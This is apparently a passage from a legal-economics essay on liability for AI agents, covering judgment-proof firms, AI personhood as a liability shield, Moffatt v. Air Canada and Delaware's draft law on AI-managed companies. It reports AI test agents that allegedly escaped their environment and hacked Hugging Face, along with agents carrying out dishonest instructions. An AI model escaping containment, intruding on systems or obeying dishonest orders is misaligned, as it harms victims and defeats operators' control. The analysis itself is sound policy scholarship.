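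The general point comes from the economist Steven Shavell. A party is "judgment proof" if it can't pay everything it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a liability of $100,000 exactly like one that creates a liability of $30,000. In his model, *x* is the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, *ℓ* is the loss and *y* is what the injurer owns. The best level of care for everyone together minimises

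*x* + *p*(*x*)*ℓ*,

but an injurer who owns less than the loss, has to pay regardless of fault and cares only about average outcomes minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*y*.

For the supplier, the tests reduce the first sum from $100,000 to $85,000 and raise the second from $2,000 to $60,500.

Judgment-proof parties may also take part in activities they should avoid altogether. Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. On a smaller scale, a parts business that earns $50,000 a year without testing but causes $100,000 a year in expected harm is profitable for its owners and a net loss for everyone else.

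The problem is milder under a negligence rule, by which an injurer who took proper care owes nothing. The tests would then remove the owners' whole risk of having to pay, instead of three-quarters of it. That would save 2% of the amount at stake, so the tests would be worthwhile with $3 million at stake. But a buyer who received bad parts despite the tests would recover nothing. A seller who promises a standard is usually liable for missing it, even if careful, so the $4 million figure fits the buyer's contract claim better. The $3 million figure fits a claim by a machine operator who was injured by the parts and has to prove carelessness.

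Insurance could cover the gap, but the supplier has little reason to buy it. Without the tests, a fair premium for $5 million of cover would be $100,000 a year, and 98% of it would pay for losses that the owners would not otherwise bear. If the law made the supplier buy cover, an insurer that could check whether the owners sent each batch to the laboratory would charge $25,000 instead of $100,000 if they did, and the owners would gain $15,000 a year by testing. If the insurer couldn't check, testing wouldn't lower the premium, and the owners would have even less reason to test than they had without insurance.

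AI agents may be easier to insure than people in this respect, because an insurer can read their logs. But logs don't show every kind of care. An insurer might see that the operator tested an update, but not whether the tests were any good. Shavell similarly doubts whether an insurer can tell how well a utility trains the people who run its reactor.

A legislature could instead require a minimum level of assets, a remedy that Shavell (2005) examined. A minimum of $4 million would give the supplier's owners a reason to test. It would also close the business if they didn't have that much, even if the parts' value to customers far outweighed the risk of harm.

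### Splitting one business into ten

A minimum also has to be hard for owners to avoid. Suppose the law sets the minimum in proportion to a business's size, and the supplier's owners have put in the required $4 million. They then split the orders, the risk and the money evenly among ten companies. A $5 million loss is as likely as before, but whichever company causes it has only $400,000. Testing all the batches still costs $60,000, but now saves the owners only 1.5% of $400,000, or $6,000. To restore the incentive, each company would need $4 million, or $40 million in total for the same amount of business.

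People used companies to limit their personal liability long before AI. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York pedestrian hurt by a taxi found that its owner had divided a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this arrangement was not enough by itself to make the owner personally liable.

Splitting a fleet takes some paperwork and human attention for each company, but entities run by AI agents could cost almost nothing to create. That low cost is one of three features that the economist Claudio Zucca builds into a model in *Personhood for AI Entities* (November 2026), whose abstract appears in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026). Zucca treats personhood for AI as a grant of limited liability and asks when that is compatible with an efficient level of care. If entities are nearly free, a capital requirement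 for each one becomes ineffective. Making the entities somewhat larger doesn't help much, because even those made up of a few units keep most of their protection from liability.

The second feature is that many entities run on the same model. Suppose 1,000 suppliers each have a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss. If the accidents are unrelated, about 20 suppliers have one in a typical year. An insurer that collects $100,000 from each supplier takes in $100 million and pays out about the same. But if the 2% is the chance of a flaw in the model that makes all 1,000 agents accept the same forged certificate, the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $5 billion about once in fifty years. The average annual payout is the same, but pooling the risk no longer makes it manageable.

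Shared defects also make the developer's care matter most, because no single supplier can fix the model. Yet according to Zucca, the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm under current liability rules. Zucca compares this to securitisation, in which a bank bundles its loans and sells them to investors. A bank that has sold its loans has less reason to care whether the borrowers repay, so regulators make it keep at least 5% of the risk. The developer is like the bank, and the victims are like investors who never chose the investment and can't price it.

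Limited liability is easier to justify when the people who bear the loss could have bargained over it. A buyer of parts could have asked for a guarantee or a lower price, but a machine operator who loses a hand and had never heard of the supplier had no chance to bargain.

In Zucca's model, the developer would take efficient care only if it bore nearly all of the loss that the businesses using its AI can't pay. In the parts case, that is close to $4.9 million. If nobody can observe the developer's safety work, it would have to bear the full $5 million for harm that its defects cause. A 5% share of the unpaid loss, by comparison, would be $245,000. The 5% rule serves a different purpose, as Zucca notes, but the gap indicates how far existing practice is from what Zucca's model requires.

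The third feature is that rules that set capital by the risk of insolvency give almost no reward for preventing disasters that happen only in the worst years. European insurers, for example, have to hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years. Suppose the flaw in the shared model has a 0.4% chance of causing a disaster each year. Because this is below 0.5%, the rule requires no capital for it. A developer that cut the chance to 0.1% would prevent $15 million of expected harm a year across the 1,000 suppliers, but the capital requirement for the flaw would still be zero. The rule does what its designers wanted, which is to keep insurers solvent in all but the worst years.

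Zucca proposes three remedies: adding up liability across all entities under common control, making developers liable for harm from defects in their models and having them hold capital to pay for it, and judging capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by solvency. The first would undo the split into ten companies, because any of them could then call on the whole $4 million. But it would need a register showing who controls each entity, and owners who want to hide their control will use relatives and foreign companies. The second needs a way to tell a defect in the model from a mistake by the business that used it. If the supplier told its agent to accept any certificate with a stamp on it, the developer has a good defence. There may also be no developer to sue when a business runs a model that anyone can download.

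These results come from a model, and actual owners may be more careful than it assumes, out of conscience or concern for their reputation. But the conclusion about cheap splitting needs few assumptions, and it is a problem for the A-corp, the AI-run company that Arbel and colleagues propose. They favour ordinary limited liability for its owners "absent countervailing evidence", because ordinary companies are the closest comparison. They are stricter about the A-corp itself, which couldn't escape a debt by arguing that one of its sub-agents had exceeded its authority. That rule settles which A-corp owes the money, but it doesn't help a victim if that A-corp is one of a thousand and has $500. An owner of an ordinary company usually can't set up a thousand more in an afternoon, which seems a good reason to treat the two differently.

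### AI persons as liability shields

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant replied that year that people would abuse such a status to shield themselves from liability, and that robots would violate people's rights without anyone being held accountable.

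Their main example of a shield is the International Tin Council, which a group of states set up to control the tin market. The Council ran up large debts and could not pay them after the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors tried to sue the member states, but the British courts held that the creditors had dealt with the Council, a separate legal person, and found no rule in English or international law that made its members pay. The judges had no precedent for an entity of this kind. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant expect the same problem with electronic persons, because the first victims would come to court before anyone had worked out what lay behind the status.

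*From Slaves to Synths* (2026) repeats the warning nine years later, arguing that personhood could let people "hide behind synthetic fronts" and that company law already struggles with the moral hazards of limited liability. It adds that AI can take part in commerce without a new kind of legal person.

Supporters of AI persons can reply that a legislature knows about these dangers and can require capital or insurance, or let courts hold the entity's owners liable. All three can work, but each has a weak point. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant point out that money can be taken out of an account as easily as it is put in, so a capital minimum that applies only on the day of registration may protect nobody a year later. Insurance needs an insurer that can observe how much care is taken, and it may run out when one defect causes harm in many places at once.

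Courts already look through a company to its owners, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, when someone uses the company to commit fraud. They do it rarely and somewhat unpredictably. Suppose the supplier's owners have $5 million of their own, and a court would make them pay in one case in ten. On average they stand to lose $590,000 when an accident happens, and the laboratory tests save them only $8,850 a year, so they still skip the tests. A court would have to look through the company in about four cases out of five before the tests became worth $60,000 to them. A rule that makes owners pay automatically in stated circumstances, such as when the fund falls below the minimum, would do more than giving courts a general power to prevent injustice.

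If an agent's owner has died or can't be found, a court can't make the owner pay for the harm the agent caused. The victim then depends on whatever fund or insurance existed before the accident.

The reply therefore refutes the claim that AI persons must become liability shields, but it leaves the drafters responsible for preventing that outcome. If the bill omits rules on capital, insurance and claims against the owners, or leaves them to later regulations, AI persons will shield their owners from liability until those rules are in force.

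### Letting a machine do the cheating

There is fairly good experimental evidence that people are more willing to cheat through a machine than in person. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants reported the roll of a die and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they did the reporting themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and either gave it explicit rules, chose the examples it would learn from, or only set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Fewer than one in five of those who set a goal were honest.

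Participants sought dishonest results more often when they could get them without telling the machine what to do. This happened whether they chose to use the machine or had to. One plausible explanation is that people like to think of themselves as honest, and turning a dial towards profit feels less like lying than typing a false number.

Köbis and colleagues also found that language models were far more likely than human helpers to carry out fully dishonest instructions, although participants giving instructions in ordinary language didn't always ask the models to cheat more. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually didn't end it. The tests predate the current models, which may refuse more often.

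For the parts supplier, this suggests the owners may never tell the agent to ignore a doubtful certificate. They may tell it to keep costs down and then not ask how it does so. A law that made owners liable only for what they instructed would then miss most of the cases that matter, and would reward owners for keeping their instructions vague.

The evidence on whether others accept the machine as an excuse is more mixed. In an experiment by Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung (2020), people held conversations in which software suggested some of the replies. When a conversation went badly, they assigned some of the responsibility to the AI and less to their human partner. But Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) found that when a human and a machine shared control of a car and both made mistakes before a crash, people blamed the human driver more. In the survey by Lima and colleagues, participants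 wanted to punish the machine but still held its manufacturer responsible. So a company can't count on the public to blame its agent instead, though people might be more willing to do so if the agent had its own name and legal status.

### How tribunals have treated the excuse

Air Canada came close to using this excuse in a dispute over less than a thousand dollars. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver. A chatbot there advised that a traveller could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the journey. It also linked to a page that stated the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied for the refund within the week. The airline admitted that the chatbot's advice was misleading but refused to pay.

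In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to know that one page was more trustworthy than another.

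Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, which included $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. If he had accepted the argument, Moffatt would have had a claim against software with no money and Air Canada would have lost nothing, which would have been a mere shift under the test at the start of this section.

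The decision is weaker authority than its fame suggests. An employee represented Air Canada, and nobody there seems to have developed the argument. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Daly, 2024), an email discussion among legal scholars, Steve Hedley called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially, while Kelvin Low thought the passage on the chatbot must be correct. Rivers also had no statute before him that made chatbots legal persons. Under such a statute, the argument would not have been remarkable, and the airline's liability would have depended on how the legislature had divided the duties.

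The largest case so far began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities on 16 November.

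The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, despite knowing the models were dangerous, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It rejects what it calls science fiction fantasies of "rogue" AI. Attorney General Bonta said at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wells, 2026). The complaint also argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

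No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson publicly objected that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and did not blame the agents. The spokesperson also listed steps the company has taken since July, including independent reports and stronger safeguards, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

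If the law had made the agents the only wrongdoers, Hugging Face could have sought compensation only from about 700 agents with no money, and the one party that could have secured the test environment would have faced no liability. An agent's independence is a reason to hold its operator liable rather than excuse the operator, because the less foreseeable an agent's actions are, the more careful its operator should be about where to run it.

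The suit is better designed to change OpenAI's conduct than to compensate anyone for the attack. It is based on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, and it seeks court orders, the surrender of profits, the return of improperly obtained money, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to the complaint, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. A court might count many more violations, such as one for each customer the company misled. Either way, the penalties would go to public authorities, and Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim for its losses.

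Florida's Attorney General went further in a June 2026 suit over harm to users, asking the court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for what the state calls reckless and wilful conduct. Limited liability does not protect people from claims over wrongs they commit themselves, so the claim depends on what Altman did and knew. The parts supplier's owners could face a similar claim from an injured machine operator if they had told the agent to ignore failed tests. The claim would be much harder to prove if they had told it only to keep costs down.

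## Delaware's draft law on companies managed by AI agents, clause by clause

Delaware may be the first American state to write rules for companies that AI agents manage. Its draft bill would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, and test it under state supervision. More than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies have their legal home in Delaware, as Quinn notes, so its company law matters well beyond the state. Under the draft, the agent would owe duties to the company and its owner, but not to customers. How much an injured customer could recover would depend largely on the company's capital requirement, which a state official would set.

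### How the draft came about

In a 2023 essay in *Science*, the legal scholar Daniel Gervais and John Nay, the founder of the AI company Norm Ai, argued that several states' laws already seem to allow an AI agent to run a company with no human in charge.

Another legal scholar, Shawn Bayern, had described a way to do this in 2014. Someone sets up a limited liability company (LLC) and becomes its only member, the legal term for an owner. The member adopts an operating agreement (the contract that governs an LLC) under which the company does whatever a certain program decides. Then the member withdraws. If state law lets the company survive without members, the program controls a legal person that nobody owns.

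The Delaware draft blocks Bayern's method for AICs. An AIC has exactly one member, dissolves if it has none, and cannot be the member of another AIC. But its member can be an ordinary Delaware LLC, so the method might still work for that LLC if Delaware allowed an LLC to continue without members, which is doubtful.

Delaware began with a joint resolution in 2025, which led to a subcommittee of the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) to design a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which regulators relax some rules for a few businesses and watch what happens. Governor Matt Meyer announced the programme that July, although it still needed legislation (Delaware News, 2025). Around that time, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, told the commission that an AI agent could perhaps buy companies but probably couldn't start an LLC, because of the "human touches" in the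 state's rules. She added that officials had far more questions than answers, according to Government Technology.

The resulting text, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026. Its principal drafter is John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington. In July, Nay and Secretary of State Patibanda-Sanchez announced the plan together in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), which describes a public-private partnership led by Norm Ai.

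Norm Ai and the state both have an interest in the plan, since Norm Ai would help to shape rules for its own industry and the state would collect fees. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reports that company taxes and fees already bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and that Patibanda-Sanchez said a new type of company could be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues".

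No one appears to have introduced the bill by early December 2026. Cyndie Romer, a state representative on the subcommittee, has said legislators would not consider it until 2027. The bill would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax of $1,000 a year on each AIC.

### Whose acceptance counts

The draft fits Hart's theory closely. Under section 81-206, the operating agreement binds the agent even if the agent has not signed it, so no court has to decide whether software can agree to anything. The agent's duty to follow the agreement would exist because legislators had passed the Act and judges applied it.

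A committee would also have to accept each AIC. It has ten voting members, including the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, lawyers and people with experience of AI. The Secretary of State chairs it, appoints two of the ten, administers the programme and sets the minimum capital. That is a lot of control for an official who is also promoting the idea. The Chief Justice's seat is awkward too, because a dispute about an AIC that the committee approved could reach the Chief Justice's court.

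A customer's acceptance plays a smaller part. Before dealing with a customer, an AIC must tell them who owns it, that a liability shield applies, that the state doesn't endorse the test and when the test will end. A customer who goes ahead must bring any dispute to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which sits without a jury. This resembles the order form with a compulsory box to tick, except that the customer learns about the shield in time to ask for a guarantee.

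Sections 8001 and 8007 require customers in the trial to be companies or other organisations, not individuals. The buyer of machine parts would qualify, but a shop like Andon Market could not sell to ordinary shoppers. Individuals could still be harmed by what the companies in the trial sell. A worker who loses a hand while operating a machine fitted with bad parts would not have received the disclosure or accepted anything.

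### The duties of the agent, the company and the owner

The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes autonomous decisions and acts on "specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision. Under Section 81-102, the agent counts as a person only in its role as a company's manager. It can't be a member of the company, so it can't own it. Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, considers a much larger change, in which a self-aware AI has legal personhood and can serve as a director, partner or member in its own right.

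Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, describes the proposal as giving an AI agent its own legal entity, but "its own" is misleading. The entity belongs to the member, and the agent works for it. These are the main duties:

| Section | Who owes it | Duty | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81-206 | The agent | Follow the operating agreement | The company or its member |
| 81-301 | The agent | Manage the company in line with the Act and keep a signed record of every action | Nobody named |
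| 81-303 | The company | Pay its own debts | Its creditors |
| 81-402 and 81-403 | The member | Keep the company adequately capitalised | The company's creditors, on its behalf |
| 81-405 | The member | Show loyalty and care towards the company | Nobody named |

The agent can't enforce anything. If the operating agreement promised it a budget for laboratory tests and the member refused to pay, the agent would have no claim. In Hohfeld's terms, it has some duties and a power to commit the company, but no claims of its own.

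Section 81-702 lets only the member start a lawsuit in the company's name. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the company can sue "at the agent's direction", but under the draft the agent would need the member to bring the case. The rule works badly when the member is the wrongdoer. Suppose the parts supplier owns an AIC and neglects it so badly that it loses its best customers. The supplier has breached its duty of care to the AIC, but only the supplier can sue in the AIC's name. A court-appointed receiver or a bankruptcy trustee might be able to step in later.

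The draft never states that the AI agent owes the company the duties of loyalty and care that a human manager normally owes. A court could infer these duties, because the manager is legally the company's agent and the draft leaves ordinary principles of law in place. Suing the software for breaching them would achieve little, because it has no money.

The draft mostly takes the safe approach to what "the agent" refers to, which is to attach debts to a registered company. The public certificate names the company and its member and states that an AI agent is in charge, but it doesn't name the agent. If the company loses its manager, the member has 30 days to designate another and must run the business in the meantime. The supplier could therefore switch models the day before a delivery is due, and the AIC would still owe the parts.

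### What the agent knows, and whether it can obey

Section 81-103 contains the draft's most original rules. A court would presume that the agent and the company know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended everything it did and any consequences an ordinarily prudent human would have foreseen.

If the forged certificate names a laboratory that closed in 2019, and the closure was in the model's training data, a court would presume that the AIC knew the certificate was suspect, even if nothing in the agent detected the problem. This presumption may not matter for the buyer's contract claim, which doesn't depend on what the seller knew. It could decide a claim for fraud or carelessness, where the defendant's state of mind counts. Abbott and Sarch worried about crimes with no guilty mind behind them,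 and for civil claims the draft addresses that absence by presuming knowledge.

The rule on knowledge may go too far. A capable model can derive a great deal given enough time, and the draft doesn't limit how long the derivation might take or how much it might cost. The rule on intention could also hurt victims. Many liability policies exclude harm that the policyholder intended, so an insurer might refuse to pay for an accident that the law presumes the agent meant to cause. A company could probably try to rebut these presumptions with evidence, but the draft doesn't state how strong that evidence must be.

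Nothing in section 81-103 extends the company's presumed knowledge to the member, whose own liability often depends on what it knew or should have known. But the member may read every record the company keeps, so a buyer could argue that the member should have known what those records showed.

None of this makes the agent better at recognising a duty. The committee must be satisfied that the applicant understands what it is testing and has a plan to monitor the test, end it, and protect customers if it fails. The applicant doesn't have to show that the agent can tell a good certificate from a bad one, or that it would refuse to ship bad parts when refusing costs money. The administrator has ten business days to review an application, and the committee normally has to decide within 30 calendar days of filing, which leaves little time to check either.

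The draft also doesn't require a new test when the agent changes. The operating agreement has to summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training, but the member can change all three without amending the agreement as long as the summary remains correct. A summary such as "a large language model with access to email and payments" would still be correct after almost any change of model. The committee could fix this by rule, because it can add its own requirements for applicants.

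Applicants could also ask for waivers of particular state laws or licensing requirements during the test. The agency responsible for a rule could veto its waiver. This matters because Delaware has refused to license AI as nurses or doctors. Criminal and consumer protection law would still apply in full.

### Stopping a company that an agent manages

The administrator could suspend or end a test immediately and order the AIC's dissolution under section 8009. The administrator would need reasonable grounds to believe that the participant, the business that owns the AIC, has broken certain laws, departed from the approved plan or acted against the state's interests, or is about to do so. An applicant would have to swear that it can shut the agent down.

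The participant could appeal to the committee, which the Secretary of State also chairs, but could not appeal further. Businesses may find this harsh, but the power to stop an agent quickly is probably the most valuable part of the draft for potential victims.

The wording has a gap because the grounds concern what the participant does. If the agent begins to forge certificates without the supplier's knowledge, a lawyer could argue that the supplier has not engaged in forgery. The Court of Chancery has a broader power to dissolve an AIC, at the request of a creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General, if the AIC's activities are unlawful, its capital is inadequate or it is acting outside its stated purpose.

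These sanctions penalise the member, which loses a business, but do not help a buyer who has already suffered a loss. The agent loses nothing that the draft recognises as its own, and the same model could be handling another company's orders within the hour.

A test can last at most 24 months, and the whole programme at most 30. When a test ends, the participant must carry out any continuing duties or find someone else who will. A buyer with a delivery due the following month would therefore not lose it just because the test was over. Late claims are less secure. A dissolved AIC can publish a notice after which most unknown claimants have three years to sue, but participants have to keep their records for only two years after leaving the programme. If a buyer's machines fail in the third year, the records needed to prove a valid claim might no longer exist.

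### A shield and a duty that conflict

Section 81-303 makes the company's debts the company's alone. A creditor can sometimes reach an owner by arguing that a company was merely the owner's instrument, or that it acted as the owner's agent. The draft rules out both arguments if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" when the conduct occurred. To meet that description, an AIC must:

- be able to continue in business
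- have enough capital for its line of business
- be able to pay its debts as they fall due
- have assets greater than its liabilities, including contingent ones, plus the minimum capital
- hold the minimum capital in cash or something close to it.

The member remains liable if it used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let the company do business that the member knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. "Wilful" has an unusually wide meaning here and covers violations by someone who should have known that the law prohibited the conduct. Section 81-302 also preserves liability for the member's own conduct, so an injured machine operator could still argue that the supplier was careless in choosing an agent that couldn't read certificates.

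The provisions so far seem like those for an ordinary company, with some capital rules added. Section 81-402 also obliges the member to pay in more money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and section 81-403 lets a creditor enforce that obligation. Together, these two sections could undo the member's limited liability.

Suppose the minimum capital is $1 million, and the supplier's AIC has assets of $1.2 million and liabilities of $100,000. It passes, because its assets exceed the $1.1 million total of its liabilities and the minimum capital. Then the buyer wins its claim for $5 million. Liabilities rise to $5.1 million, so the AIC now needs assets of more than $6.1 million. The supplier would have to pay in over $4.9 million, which is enough for the AIC to pay the buyer in full and still hold its minimum.

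Section 81-303 suggests that a buyer could not insist on the top-up, because it protects the member from paying the company's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". Another clause limits a member's liability for claims after dissolution to whatever it received from the company after that date, and the member can dissolve the company whenever it likes. The buyer's lawyer would reply that the top-up is the member's own debt to the company, not the company's debt to the buyer. Ordinary LLC laws often contain both a liability shield and a right for creditors to enforce contributions. The two seldom clash because members owe only the sums they promised, whereas under the draft the sum grows with the company's debts.

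Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the purpose, as with any limited liability company, is to ensure that owners "are not automatically liable" for its debts. A court might well follow that purpose, but the legislature should settle the point before passing the bill, since almost everything about who pays depends on it.

### What the parts buyer would recover

When the draft is applied to the parts case, the supplier joins the sandbox, sets up an AIC and becomes its member. The agent makes the required disclosures, promises parts that meet the standard and ships parts that don't. The agent acts for the AIC, so the AIC owes the buyer $5 million.

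The table shows what the buyer recovers if the shield holds, the AIC has only the minimum capital, and no exception applies. One supplier has $100,000 in total and the other has $6 million.

| Minimum capital | Supplier with $100,000 | Supplier with $6 million |
|---|---|---|
| No AIC, so the supplier itself owes | $100,000 | $5 million |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
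| $1 million | Cannot take part | $1 million |
| $4 million | Cannot take part | $4 million |
| $5 million | Cannot take part | $5 million |

With a low minimum, the richer supplier gains a great deal, because it can put a dangerous line of business into an AIC and keep the rest of its money out of reach. It could do much the same today with an ordinary subsidiary, but the buyer could still argue that the subsidiary was a mere instrument of its owner. Given the earlier figures for the cost of laboratory tests, the minimum would have to be about $4 million to give the supplier a financial reason to test its parts.

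If creditors can enforce the top-up instead, the buyer recovers what it would have recovered without an AIC, whatever the minimum capital is. The richer supplier pays the full $5 million. The poorer one pays the $100,000 it has, and its owners pay nothing, because every participant in the sandbox has to be an entity and most will have limited liability of their own.

The draft doesn't give a figure or formula for the minimum, or require it to rise with the risk. The requirement that the company have enough capital for its line of business helps somewhat, because a court could hold that $10,000 was never enough for a seller of safety-critical parts. The supplier would then lose its protection against the instrument and agency arguments, but the buyer would still have to win one of them.

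Section 81-704 could also reduce what the buyer collects. It requires the AIC to reimburse its member for amounts the member incurs in lawsuits because it is the member, unless the claim arises from the member's breach of its duties to the company or of the limits on distributions. If the buyer sues both the AIC and the supplier, the supplier's legal fees could come out of the same fund the buyer hopes to recover from. The exceptions do not include fraud against outsiders, although a court would probably refuse to make the AIC reimburse a member for that.

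The draft doesn't require insurance, though an AIC may buy it. *Brave New World*, a post on The D&O Diary, a blog about insurance for directors and officers, says the AIC is arguably an entirely new challenge for that industry. Such policies protect the people who run companies, and no person runs an AIC.

### The case for the bill

Supporters argue mainly that an AIC gives victims somebody to sue. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that legal form creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that studied the sandbox, points out that the investment bank Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to stock trading platforms. He argues that no clear party is accountable when agents' transactions go wrong.

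Morgan Stanley is a poor example of this problem, since anyone harmed by its agents can sue the bank. Air Canada likewise had to pay for its chatbot's mistake. The argument is stronger when nobody can identify who runs an agent, but people who hide their agents are unlikely to apply for a licence, deposit capital and open their records to an audit. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez warn that companies run by agents will move offshore, beyond any court's reach, if they have no legal way to operate. Some may, but a sandbox would mainly attract those already willing to obey the law.

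The argument from records is stronger. The agent has to document every action, the participant has to keep all the agent's inputs and outputs, and the administrator can inspect them. Few human managers leave records this complete. But the draft doesn't require anyone to keep these records where the agent and its owner can't alter them, and it gives the buyer no right to see them. A buyer would have to sue and then ask the court to order their disclosure.

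Supporters also want to learn from the trial before AI-run companies become common. That seems reasonable, since the committee would have to publish a final report. But the trial matters less than what happens after it. Patibanda-Sanchez has said she wants to move the AIC Act "out of the sandbox" if the tests go well. One chapter of the draft contains the liability shield and the capital rules, and another contains the committee, the disclosures and the ban on individual customers. If legislators made only the chapter with the shield permanent, anyone with enough capital could set up hundreds of AICs and sell to the public without telling customers about the shield.

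### The case against it

In October 2026 James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, opened an investigation. The committee's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to potential harm and a lack of transparency. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), Comer asked Governor Meyer for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. The governor's office replied that it was reviewing Comer's letter. The draft requires applicants to describe the risks to customers and the public, but no independent body has to check their description.

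TechSpot also reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the shield looks too generous and lacks a well-developed justification. Owners of an ordinary LLC also have limited liability, usually without any minimum capital, but a human manager who carelessly approves dangerous parts can be personally liable to people injured by them. In an AIC that manager is software with no money, so the victim has one fewer defendant to sue. Enough extra capital could make up for this, but the state has not named a figure, and until it does, the gap supports Baker's criticism.

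Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that another legal scholar, Ann Lipton, doubts the shield would work at all. One reason to take that doubt seriously is that the shield conflicts with the top-up duty. A failed shield would help victims, but it would remove what Zeberkiewicz calls the incentive to join. The main attraction would then be the waivers from other regulations, which do not obviously benefit the public.

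Jenkins asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. When a reporter asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he conceded that it could but said he did not believe a company would do that. The draft excludes only banking, so the committee would have to use its power to keep out other businesses that could cause enormous losses.

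The secrecy rules are harder to defend. Records that participants give the state would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Supporters can reply that companies won't describe their models candidly if competitors can read the description, and that other agencies, grand juries and the state auditor could still see the records. These arguments justify hiding source code, but not section 8011's treatment of complaints. The section keeps complaints out of the public record even after the state has passed them to another agency. It also forbids the participant to reveal them to the general public unless a law requires it, so a second buyer of parts might never learn that the first had complained.

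### The duty that the agent would have

In the notation for commitments, which lists the debtor, the creditor, the condition and the result, the draft creates three obligations that matter to the parts buyer:

C(agent, AIC, the agent is its manager, the agent follows the Act and the operating agreement)

C(AIC, buyer, the buyer pays, parts that meet the standard arrive)

C(member, AIC, capital falls short, the member makes up the difference)

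The agent's duty is attributed, and it is not owed to the buyer. If the operating agreement required the agent to check every certificate and the agent skipped one, it would have wronged the AIC and perhaps the supplier, but not the buyer.

The draft comes close to making the agent liable. An operating agreement may not relieve any "person" of liability for intentional misconduct. The agent, as manager, counts as a person, and any foreseeable harm it causes is presumably intentional. But this liability is hardly enforceable, because only the AIC or its member could sue, and they would be suing software that owns nothing. They would replace the agent instead. The duties backed by money belong to the AIC and its member.

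Whether the duty guides the agent depends on the software and the member's instructions. An operator could give the agent the whole operating agreement to read, and some models might follow it even when breaking it would bring an advantage. Others might follow it until they learned how small the fine was. The draft would treat both kinds of agent the same way unless the committee used its rule-making power to require testing each agent before it took charge of a company.

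## Keeping duties on people instead of AI agents

Delaware's draft would give the agent duties to its company, but a legislature could instead give the agent no duties and keep them on people. American law mostly does this already by treating a program as the tool of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated. Several states have gone further and ruled out legal personhood for AI. The European Union makes developers pay for some of the harm that defective software causes. Some scholars want the law to set duties for the agent but require its developer to design it to follow them.

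### What state laws refuse

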